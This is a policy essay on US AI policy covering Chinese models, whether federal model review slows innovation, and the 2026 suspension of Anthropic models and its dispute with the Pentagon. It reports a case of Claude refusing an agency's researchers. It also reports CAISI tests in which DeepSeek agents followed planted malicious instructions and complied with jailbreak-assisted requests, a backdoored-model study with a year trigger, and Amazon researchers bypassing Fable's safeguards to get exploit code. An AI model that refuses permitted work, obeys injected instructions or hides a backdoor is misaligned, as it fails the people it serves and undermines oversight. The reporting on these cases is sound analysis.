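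The Action Plan calls for keeping foreign adversaries' information and communications technology, including software, out of American data centres. That wording may not cover electrical transformers or batteries. Congress has gone further for the Pentagon, barring it from buying batteries from six Chinese companies starting in October 2027.

A complete ban on Chinese parts would slow construction when power is already scarce. Buyers often wait two years or more for a large transformer. It would be cheaper to focus on parts that can receive instructions from outside. A steel cabinet can come from anywhere, but a battery controller with a radio should be inspected and kept on a separate network from anything important. Spare transformers would also help after sabotage or a storm.

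### Chinese models in American products

Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, was the basis for 69 percent of new adaptations of open models by February 2026, up from 1 percent two years earlier. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* cites that figure and adds that most American AI start-ups seem to use Chinese weights somewhere. Sequoia invests in such companies, so it is well placed to judge, but it offers this only as an impression. Fedasiuk goes further, saying Chinese models handle a majority of the world's AI workloads. Such counts can mislead if they rely on one source of data. Chinese models are very popular on OpenRouter, a service that passes questions to many different models, but Epoch AI points out that most Claude users probably don't go through it.

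These models may be popular partly because of the chip controls. *Two Loops* (2026), from the congressional commission USCC, describes how China has organised its AI industry around open models and fast adoption, and leaves open whether it did so by preference or from necessity.

The risks to an American company depend on how it uses DeepSeek's model. If it sends questions to DeepSeek's own service, its data goes to China. If it downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines, the weights can't send data by themselves, because they are only a file of numbers. But if the company gives the model tools, such as access to email, an outsider may trick the model into misusing them.

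CAISI measured that danger in September 2025, in its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. When testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, the model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. It also repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often. The gap between 94 and 8 percent is too large to be explained by CAISI looking for faults, which a reader might suspect because CAISI has a duty to promote American AI and the administration had asked for tests of political bias. The result is for a model from May 2025, however, and may not hold for later ones.

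A deliberate back door would be worse than weak safeguards. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and code with security holes when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't remove this behavior, and a tester who didn't know the trigger would probably have missed it. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek found no such trigger, but it could easily have missed one.

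In 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious flaws about 19 percent of the time, and about 27 percent of the time when told that the code was for an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was probably an accidental effect of political training.

### Ban, test or leave alone?

Senator Josh Hawley proposed in January 2025 to ban imports of Chinese AI. Texas, New York and other states banned DeepSeek only from government devices. Fedasiuk describes two camps in the debate that followed Kimi K3. One wants to restrict Chinese models or keep them out of American infrastructure, partly for security and partly because it believes their makers stole American technology. The other depends on these models and objects to the cost of losing them. Huang said American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that are cheaper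 than American ones, and the investor Bill Gurley argued that licensing open models would violate free-market principles.

A ban would protect American users from a bad model, but it wouldn't stop attackers from using it. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attacking a simulated company network, and criminals abroad can download it regardless of American law. A ban might even leave American defenders less familiar with a model that attackers use.

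Fedasiuk would use sanctions to punish laboratories for industrial-scale fraud, but not for distillation itself. Just Security proposes phased sanctions along with Entity List designations. In April, a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would direct the government to identify and punish such campaigns. Sanctions on Moonshot could stop American companies from paying for its service, but they would be much harder to apply to weights that a start-up had downloaded for free a year earlier.

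Testing is the easiest option because CAISI needs nobody's permission to examine a published model. The results would help a business decide, for example, whether a model that is safe enough to summarise reports should also have access to email and payments. A ban is easier to justify for power companies and the armed forces, because a missed back door could be disastrous and they can usually afford an alternative. Most other businesses would lose more from a ban than they gained, particularly since the best open-weight models are Chinese. A good American open-weight model would reduce their dependence on Chinese models more than a ban would.

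### Is it still worth guarding the weights?

Guarding weights still matters, even though a Chinese company can learn a lot by paying for a model's answers. Distillation gives the company only part of the model's ability, and only after the developer has released the model. Stolen weights would provide all of that ability at once, without the developer's safeguards or supervision, so a spy agency that wants to break into a power company would much rather have them.

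Distillation makes stolen weights less valuable to a commercial rival. A company that stole the best American model on its release day would now gain about half a year. If it could no longer follow American work so closely, it would gain more than a year, by ChinaTalk's estimate. Curbing distillation would give China a stronger reason to steal weights, so security for the weights needs to improve at the same time.

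Chip controls hinder a commercial thief, who would need many chips to serve customers, but they hardly affect a hacker.

A developer with a limited security budget should protect its unreleased models first, because theft is the only one of these routes that could give a rival access to them.

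## Does federal involvement slow innovation?

Testing a model, vetting the people who build it and inspecting the parts in a data centre all take time or money that a developer could have spent on its next model. Critics of federal involvement think these demands would grow until they outweighed the benefit, and that the United States could lose the lead over China that Washington was trying to protect.

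### The critics' case

Supporters of market-led AI policy point to the internet as their favourite precedent. R Street Institute's *Winning the AI Future* (2025) says that thirty years ago the United States and Europe had roughly equal talent and innovative companies. Americans could launch digital products without asking permission, while Europe regulated from the top down. The United States now has 75 percent of the world's unicorns (start-ups worth at least $1 billion) by value, and Europe has 3 percent. R Street fears that AI rules will do the same damage in America. Legislators across the country introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, and a start-up or an open-source project would find it much harder than Google to keep up with the resulting laws.

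Writers at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, argue that too much regulation would freeze competition, entrench dominant companies, and drive talent and investment abroad. They compare the United States with nineteenth-century China, which resisted railways and factories and was outmatched within decades. Even so, they want the government to ensure that AI systems are tested for fairness and reliability.

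Loesel (2026) raises the political objection in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, published by the James Madison Institute. If a company can't sell a model until officials clear it, the officials can demand almost anything in return. They might first ask for safeguards against cyberweapons, and a later administration might ask the company to "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy on X". Loesel thinks China's licensing of chatbots grew out of a simple registry in a similar way.

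The critics are describing several different kinds of harm, and each would leave its own evidence.

| Cause of the harm | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Delay | Products arrive later, by about the length of the review |
| Compliance costs | Fewer start-ups, while large companies hardly suffer |
| Uncertainty | Investors hold back when a rule is new or vague, and return once it is clear |
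| Political misuse | Decisions depend on a company's relations with the White House |
| Rules that open-weight developers can't follow | Fewer published American models, and more use of foreign ones |

Much of the critics' case is against mandatory approval. Loesel wrote a month before Trump signed the June 2026 order, whose testing scheme is voluntary.

But a voluntary scheme may not stay voluntary in practice. In *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics approves of the order's main choices but warns that classified benchmarks and federal decisions about who is covered could still turn into gatekeeping that favours established companies. Wayne Crews has a similar worry about the "trusted partners" who get models early. In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump EO on AI recognizes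 innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, he fears that cooperation on security will become industrial policy under another name.

### The fiftieth employee

When a French company hires its fiftieth employee, it takes on new legal duties, such as creating a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen used this threshold to study that effect.

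The researchers found that the share of companies that innovate falls sharply just below 50 employees. Companies just under the threshold might differ from others for some unrelated reason, so the researchers also looked at how companies responded when demand grew in their export markets. Companies generally patented more, but those just below the threshold increased their patenting much less. They seem to have avoided growth that would have brought new duties.

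Aghion and colleagues then fitted an economic model to these results. They estimate that the duties act like a 2.6 percent tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7 percent, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent. Most of the loss comes from companies that have already reached a certain size, so large companies are affected too.

The harm was confined to minor improvements. The most original patents didn't suffer, apparently because a company that is going to cross the threshold wants an invention big enough to carry it well past 50 employees. But which kind of innovation suffers evidently depends on the rule. *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, 2026) describes the opposite pattern after Europe introduced its privacy law, when some companies gave up radical new products in favour of small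 improvements. The first pattern might be reassuring about frontier AI, where developers are trying for large advances.

An AI developer would find it hard to avoid review by keeping a model just below the June order's threshold for hacking ability, because the threshold is classified. Hacking also draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, so limiting a model's hacking ability would likely make it worse at programming. A company that weakened its best product this way would lose more than it gained by avoiding a month of voluntary review.

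### What Europe's privacy law did

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It limits what companies may do with Europeans' personal data and allows fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue. Opponents of AI regulation often cite it because economists have had several years to measure its effects.

The most dramatic estimate comes from Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022). *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and concluded that the law drove out about a third of the apps and halved the number of new ones. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps at the time. The number of apps had fallen by more than 116,000 on a single day in late March, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple's store, which was subject to the same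 law, lost only about a tenth of its apps in the months after it took effect and had lost nearly as many in the months before.

Janßen and colleagues had considered changes in Google's policies and judged that they came at the wrong time to explain the fall. Even so, the comparison with Apple makes it hard to believe that the law removed a third of all apps, though it may well have made some unviable, as the Oxford researchers accept.

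The evidence on investment is better. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared changes in European and American venture-capital deals over the same months, so a worldwide boom or slump would cancel out. They first estimated that the number of European deals fell 17.6 percent relative to American ones. The final version, which used more than five years of data, put the fall at 26.1 percent, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The fall was about 30 percent for companies less than three years old. The overall effect was larger in the first six months than in the next six, though some of it lasted.

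Comparing investment in Europe with investment in America can't show whether Europe had a slump or only America had a boom. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, reduce this problem by also comparing industries that depend heavily on data with industries that don't. They still find a relative fall of 19.2 percent in European deals with American investors and no European ones.

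So the law probably reduced investment in Europe somewhat. Compliance costs and uncertainty seem to be the cause, since young companies lost the most and part of the effect faded as the rules became familiar. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen cite a study of 61 countries in which companies heavily exposed to European markets lost an average of 8 percent of their profits. Small technology companies lost more, while big IT service providers had no significant loss.

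This evidence applies best to broad AI laws covering thousands of businesses, which R Street fears states will pass. It is a poor guide to the effects of reviewing a few frontier models, because OpenAI and Google can easily afford compliance lawyers. If they resemble the big IT providers, a broad law might even help them against smaller rivals.

Uncertainty could affect companies of any size. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen find that research on regulation is mixed, but research on uncertainty fairly consistently shows that companies postpone investment when they can't predict the rules. Attempts to remove rules can have the same effect. In their view, Trump's order against "burdensome" state AI laws may discourage innovation because it leaves the legal position unclear.

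### Waiting for approval

Medical devices are a better comparison for frontier models than phone apps are, since an American company must submit a high-risk device to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first company with a new type of device waited 34 percent (7.2 months) longer for approval than the companies that followed it. That implies waits of about 28 months for the first company and 21 months for the others. Stern puts the cost of the extra delay at no less than 7 percent of the total cost of bringing such a device to market. Small companies were less likely to go first, perhaps because they were less able to afford the wait.

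The technology's novelty had little to do with the delay. Approval became meaningfully faster once the FDA published objective guidelines, so much of the wait seems to have occurred because the agency hadn't yet decided what evidence it wanted. Based on Stern's results, the secrecy around the White House's AI testing framework is likely to slow reviews, although the order's 30-day limit prevents a delay close to seven months.

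*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, Cato Institute, 2023) compares types of medical device for which the FDA relaxed its rules with types for which it did not. The types with looser rules gained more new technologies, and better ones, especially from small and inexperienced companies. The paper estimates that similar changes across 2,500 other types could be worth up to $55 billion a year. That estimate assumes deregulation would work as well for those types as for the ones the FDA chose, which were probably the safest candidates.

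Testing can also help a market. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) compared American and European rules for coronary stents, the small tubes that hold open a blocked artery. Europe required manufacturers to show only that a stent was safe. The FDA also required proof that it worked, which often meant a large clinical trial. Doctors could choose from an average of 39 stents in Europe and 11 in the United States. Stents sold in both markets reached Europe ten months earlier.

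However, Europeans knew much less about the stents they were buying. Twenty percent of the stents sold only in Europe had a published trial, compared with 85 percent of FDA-approved stents. European doctors' use of a stent increased and became steadier while it was going through American trials. Stents without such trials showed neither change, and Grennan and Town conclude that doctors valued the results. They estimate that the American rules were about as strict as they should have been, and that more testing would have made Europe's stent market 3 to 7 percent more valuable to doctors, patients and manufacturers combined.

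These results don't contradict Rogers, since the FDA may have required too much testing for some devices and about the right amount for stents. But the stent trials were useful because doctors could read the results. Federal reviewers of AI models publish nothing, so a hospital deciding whether to trust a new model learns nothing from the review unless the hospital is a trusted partner. Secret reviews could therefore delay models without providing much of the benefit.

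### Satellites and encryption

In 1999 the United States put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons. The Space Review reports that American manufacturers' average share of the world market then fell from 83 percent to 50 percent. *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*, in the Los Angeles Times, describes a fall of 30 percentage points in 2000 alone, to 45 percent. *The Myth of ITAR-Free*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a share of only 63 percent for 1996 to 1998. These sources must be counting different things, but they all report that the share fell. Some European manufacturers advertised their satellites as free of American controls, and Chinese operators stopped buying satellites that were subject to those controls.

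The size of the effect is much less certain. Via Satellite (2008), a trade magazine, also blames American companies for moving work to foreign suppliers. Space Foundation's *ITAR and the U.S. Space Industry* (2019) says much of the evidence about these controls has been anecdotal. None of the market-share figures has a comparison group like the American deals in the GDPR studies. Satellite operators also place few large orders a year, so a handful of contracts can change the shares considerably.

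For most of the 1990s, Washington restricted exports of strong encryption software. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, had to offer foreigners a version with weaker keys, and in 1995 a French researcher broke one of them in eight days. By 1999, companies outside the United States were selling several hundred encryption products of their own. The government dropped most of the restrictions in 2000. American software companies kept their lead. They certainly lost sales, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much. In 2015, security researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the weak keys.

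Both sets of rules limited what Americans could sell abroad, so they are weak evidence about the effects of testing models at home. They are better evidence of the risks of chip controls, or of any future rule that kept foreigners from using American models. Foreign customers who couldn't rely on American suppliers found others, and Chinese AI developers already offer an alternative.

### Is regulation why Europe is behind?

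Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in early 2025 that Europe was "late to the race" because of its digital regulations. The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025) contrasts his claim with the work of Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, Bradford (2024) argues that more basic features of the American system explain its success. European start-ups have to expand through many national markets with different laws and languages. They have less venture capital to draw on and face harsher bankruptcy laws if they fail. The United States has also been much better at attracting foreign talent.

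Bradford and the economists who studied the GDPR can both be right. If the law cost Europe 26 percent of its venture deals, repealing it would raise the number of deals by about 35 percent. If the value of Europe's unicorns rose in the same proportion, Europe's share of the world total would go from 3 percent to about 4. That gain is worth having, but it means the GDPR explains very little of the gap with America's 75 percent.

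The GDPR also took effect roughly two decades after Amazon and Google were founded. R Street could answer that Europe adopted a data-protection directive in 1995 and was more cautious even before that. Comparing the two continents can't settle the matter because they differ in so many ways.

A common standard also helped Europe achieve one of its greatest technological successes, in mobile phones. In 1987 European governments and telephone operators agreed on a single digital system, GSM, and reserved the same radio frequencies for it. A manufacturer could then design one phone for the whole continent, and Nokia and Ericsson grew into world leaders. The United States let several systems compete, and its networks took longer to become compatible. But that competition produced CDMA, a rival technology on which the next generation of phones relied. Government purchasing has also helped innovation,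 most clearly when the Pentagon and NASA bought the first integrated circuits.

A common AI test could work a little like GSM if many customers accepted its results, because a developer could then satisfy a bank, a hospital and the Pentagon with one set of evaluations. The gain would probably be smaller than it was for Nokia or the early chipmakers, though, because the frontier companies don't need the government to find them customers.

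### Small and open-weight developers

Suppose a federal review occupies 20 engineers for a month and costs a company $1 million. OpenAI would hardly notice, but a start-up with $10 million in the bank would lose a tenth of its money. Few start-ups train frontier models, so most would not face the review. That could change if the government never updated the threshold for review. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones at hacking, so a threshold based on today's leading model would soon cover much smaller developers.

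The August framework avoids this by covering only state-of-the-art closed models, but a dangerous ability may then go unreviewed once it is no longer new.

Open-weight developers can't obey a rule that tells them to monitor users or withdraw a model. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) argues that banning open models would mainly protect a small group of American companies from competition. He also thinks defenders need these models, because a $200-a-month subscription is too expensive a way to protect billions of devices from phishing, whereas a free model could run on the user's own machine. These are good arguments against a ban or a duty to keep weights secret, but weaker ones against testing a model once before publication, which an open-weight developer can do as easily as anyone else.

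Federal rules also can't explain why Chinese companies lead in open weights, since no federal rule barred publishing them. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from October 2026, suggests that the leading American companies keep even their older models closed partly because they fear distillation. It proposes giving those companies the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. If the plan worked, federal involvement would produce more open models than the market does now.

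### A month against six and a half

The critics' most direct claim is that reviews use up the American lead over China. Chinese models were about 198 days behind American ones in late 2026. If a company does nothing else during a 30-day review, the review delays public release by about 15 percent of that lead. The 90-day review in the abandoned May draft would have used 45 percent, and the 14-day review that some in the industry wanted would have used 7 percent. If trusted partners then had the model to themselves for another 30 days after a 30-day review, the total delay would be 30 percent of the lead.

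Delays from government review don't add up from one model to the next. Suppose a company finishes a new model every four months and immediately starts training the next one. If the government reviews each model for 30 days before release, every model comes out 30 days late, and the tenth is delayed no more than the first. Lawfare mentions the "compounding cost" of slowing American AI, but the delay compounds only if the review also holds back work on later models.

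In the worst case, the company can't begin training its next model until the review of the last one ends. Each model then takes five months instead of four, so the delay grows by a month with each model. After seven models, or a little under three years, the delay would exceed the company's entire lead if Chinese companies kept to their old pace.

The August framework could slow research, even though no American rule requires a company to stop training. It limits which employees can use a model during its review, and developers increasingly use their newest models to write research code. If a new model made research 20 percent faster, researchers who went without it for a 30-day review would do only as much work as they could have done with it in 25 days. Each review would therefore set the company back five days, and after ten models it would be 50 days behind, a quarter of the lead. Letting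 researchers keep using the model inside the secure environment would avoid most of this delay.

Late releases also leave a company with less revenue to spend on chips. If it releases three models a year and each raises its sales by 10 percent, a one-month delay to each costs it about 2.5 percent of its annual revenue. Lawfare points out that a company that joins a voluntary scheme also releases later than one that doesn't, and could lose customers to it. That would hurt the company more than the country, since the rival is likely to be American. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, 2026) warns businesses that depend on frontier models that the review could delay their access to new abilities.

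However, delaying a model's public release by 30 days needn't shorten the American lead by 30 days. Chinese companies that distil American models would also have to wait for the release, which would delay some of their progress. The American company still has the model during the review, so agreeing to wait doesn't immediately change what American developers can build.

Federal review may not delay a model's release if it happens while the company is doing its own tests. Developers already spend weeks looking for dangerous abilities and fixing safeguards, and the government can test the same version of the model during that time. If the federal review takes longer than the company's tests, only the extra time delays the release.

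Whether federal testing slows innovation depends on having enough testers. CAISI has averaged about two evaluations a month, so if companies submitted three models a month, each model would wait longer than the one before. Underfunding CAISI is therefore a poor way to keep testing from slowing innovation. The 30-day limit protects companies from long waits, but an overworked office might meet it by testing less thoroughly.

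Political misuse is the hardest of the critics' fears to measure. The studies of French companies, European apps and American devices all cover rules that officials applied more or less evenly. A president who disliked a company could do it far more harm than the average effects in those studies suggest, and direct federal intervention has already led to two models being withdrawn for 18 days.

### Help with power and permits

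Some federal involvement speeds companies up. Connecting a data centre to the grid sooner means every model that uses it can be trained sooner, whereas a review delays only a model's release. R Street itself wants the federal government to promote competitive energy markets and attract the world's best engineers, which is close to what Buchanan and Collins ask for.

The Institute for Progress estimates that each doubling of compute adds a little over three months of lead, so a company could make up for a lost month with about a quarter more compute. If faster permits and better access to power gave American developers that much, they could go through a full 30-day review with no overlap and be about as well off as before.

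Critics can fairly reply that Washington could speed up permits without reviewing any models, which would leave the lead up to a month longer. Federal help with power helps offset the delay from a review, but the review is worthwhile only if testers find enough to justify a delay of up to a month.

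## What happened when Washington intervened directly?

On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed an order making federal review of new models voluntary, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two best models. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide. Earlier that year, the Pentagon had tried to shut Anthropic out of defence work. Both episodes are relevant to the critics' fear that officials will use such power clumsily or vindictively.

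### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations that used it to defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), company staff, the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent a combined thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before the launch.

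Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of them. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble in which Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. An administration official told Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that Bessent pressed Anthropic to take the models down voluntarily, but they stayed up.

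At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company, until further notice, to get a licence before giving any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed. Anthropic shut off both models that evening and left its older ones running.

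Washington restored access in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for a list of approved organisations and for its own foreign employees. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The controls had lasted 18 days, and the public regained access to Fable on 1 July.

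### What was the danger?

Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger. According to Anthropic, the Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws when its safeguards should have stopped it, and in one case to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. If Anthropic is right, withdrawing Fable did little to reduce what attackers could do.

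Anthropic's account is not neutral, because the company wanted its product back. The government's account comes mainly from Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls. He told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

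Both accounts could be true. Officials may have thought the safeguards were good and still worried that someone would soon find a more serious way around them, since the underlying model had Mythos's abilities. But the government has not published its evaluation, and Rasser noted in late July that it was still unclear whether any third party had checked Amazon's claims. Amazon also develops its own models. A government that acts on one company's private complaint about another needs to be able to show that it checked the complaint.

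The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary applications for export licences, but Kessler said that Commerce can send letters like Lutnick's without their formal approval.

### Is an answer an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence. He cited two legal grounds. One is a regulation meant to keep goods and technology from the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The other is a section of a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use these grounds against every foreigner, whatever their country. The law firm also thinks Commerce had never before treated access to a model as an export.

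Access to Fable probably does not count as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can legally count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released". Fable's users send questions and receive answers without seeing the model's weights or source code. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export.

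Commerce's best reply may be that access makes distillation possible. The essay counters that a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada who used Fable, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left little for a judge to stop. Whether the department has power over remote access matters well beyond Anthropic, because it claimed that power again when it restricted rented chips in November.

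### The price of getting the models back

Anthropic trained a new *classifier*, a small AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during everyday programming, and passes them to an older model. Anthropic hasn't said how much more often, so the effect on customers is unknown.

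Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models, quickly warn officials about serious ways to bypass its safeguards, and contribute staff and computing power to joint research. Supporters of federal testing had wanted much of this, and Anthropic was already doing some of it, but it made these promises while its best product was off the market. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the licence terms, and to remove organisations from the approved list "at any time".

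Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for judging how serious a bypass is, which could make the next dispute easier to settle. The draft has four criteria: how much ability the bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must still do, and how easily others could discover it. If weaker models really could do everything in Amazon's report, that bypass would have scored low on the first criterion.

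### Did Chinese developers gain?

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised that customers anywhere could download it. Japan's Sakana promoted a model as free from the risk of export controls. Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers abroad to use open-weight models so they could control their own fate. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) presents these responses as the market's judgment of American reliability.

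The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Zhipu must have been training GLM-5.2 long before 12 June, so the order could have affected only the release date and the advertising. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 percent of OpenRouter traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of traffic among the top models in 2026. But they published on 1 July, so nearly all of that growth came before the order. OpenRouter's customers are also a poor sample of the market.

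Finding an effect would require comparing use in the weeks before and after 12 June. A shift among foreign customers but not American ones would be good evidence, because both groups lost Fable but only the foreign customers had learned that Washington might single them out. No such comparison seems to be public, and neither do any sales figures showing a shift. Customers who lost Fable could also switch to another Claude model or to OpenAI, so the first companies to benefit may well have been American. A large foreign bank might take a year or more to change suppliers, so the absence of an effect by December isn't conclusive.

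The harm to defenders was more immediate. Organisations using Mythos to find their own weaknesses lost access to it for at least two weeks, and Axios reports that this set back allied countries' cyber defences. At least 100 executives, security experts and academics wrote to the administration expressing concern. When a reporter asked whether such moves undermined American efforts to build AI alliances, the State Department replied that protecting critical technology and keeping American dominance were compatible.

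A ban on foreign nationals does less damage than Graylin and Rosenwasser argue. They say it locks most of the leading laboratories' engineers out of their own models, because up to 70 percent of technical staff were born abroad. But the rules don't count citizens or lawful residents as foreign, wherever they were born. Even if the model made research 20 percent faster, a researcher who went without it until 26 June lost only a little over two days' work.

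### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

Months before the June order, the Pentagon and Anthropic had disagreed over how the armed forces could use Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting the company for 18 months. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These were only contract terms, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

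On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to force it to comply. The threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it. More than an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, and in early March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws.

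Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than comparable models, and that Anthropic had no hidden access to it once the Pentagon had installed it. Lin also noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic after calling the company a threat. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers, but found no legal basis for the wider ban.

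The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one on 25 September. The court applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers risks from "any person", while the law in Lin's case focuses on adversaries. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse a task during an operation, even if Anthropic meant no harm. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent.

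The majority cited a case in which Claude refused to answer an agency's researchers. This seems to be the incident Lin describes at the Centers for Disease Control, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked to fix the problem. The incident is weak evidence about a version built for the military, though a commander could reasonably want a firmer guarantee.

The courts also disagreed about the motive for the designation. The appeals court found that it was a response to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and had nothing to do with the company's public advocacy (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). For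 now, the Pentagon can order contractors to remove Claude from its contracts, but Lin's permanent injunction blocks the broader measures.

Even on the appeals court's reading, the Pentagon used a supply-security law to win a dispute over contract terms. Refusing to buy Claude would have protected military operations, while barring contractors from using it in their civilian work put more pressure on Anthropic without any obvious added protection. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that a power traditionally associated with hostile or compromised suppliers could now be used against American companies whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants. This supports critics' fear that officials will use security powers for other purposes, although a court did stop the most sweeping measures.

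The June order was much less clearly part of the same dispute. Rasser thinks an observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity. But two weeks later the administration also restricted a model from OpenAI, which had no such dispute with the Pentagon.

### Does the White House now approve releases?

In late June the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which both considered about as capable as Mythos, to a small number of approved partners. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) cites a memo in which Sam Altman told his staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". The request was not legally binding, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed and publicly called the arrangement a short-term step.

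By mid-July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) was reporting that the administration dictated which companies could use new models from both developers. According to CNBC's account, relayed by Income Magazine's *Casa Albă îşi extinde controlul asupra accesului la cele mai avansate modele*, a White House official denied this, saying that testing was voluntary and that companies decided when and how widely to release their models. CNBC's sources said the White House was preparing to decide who got access.

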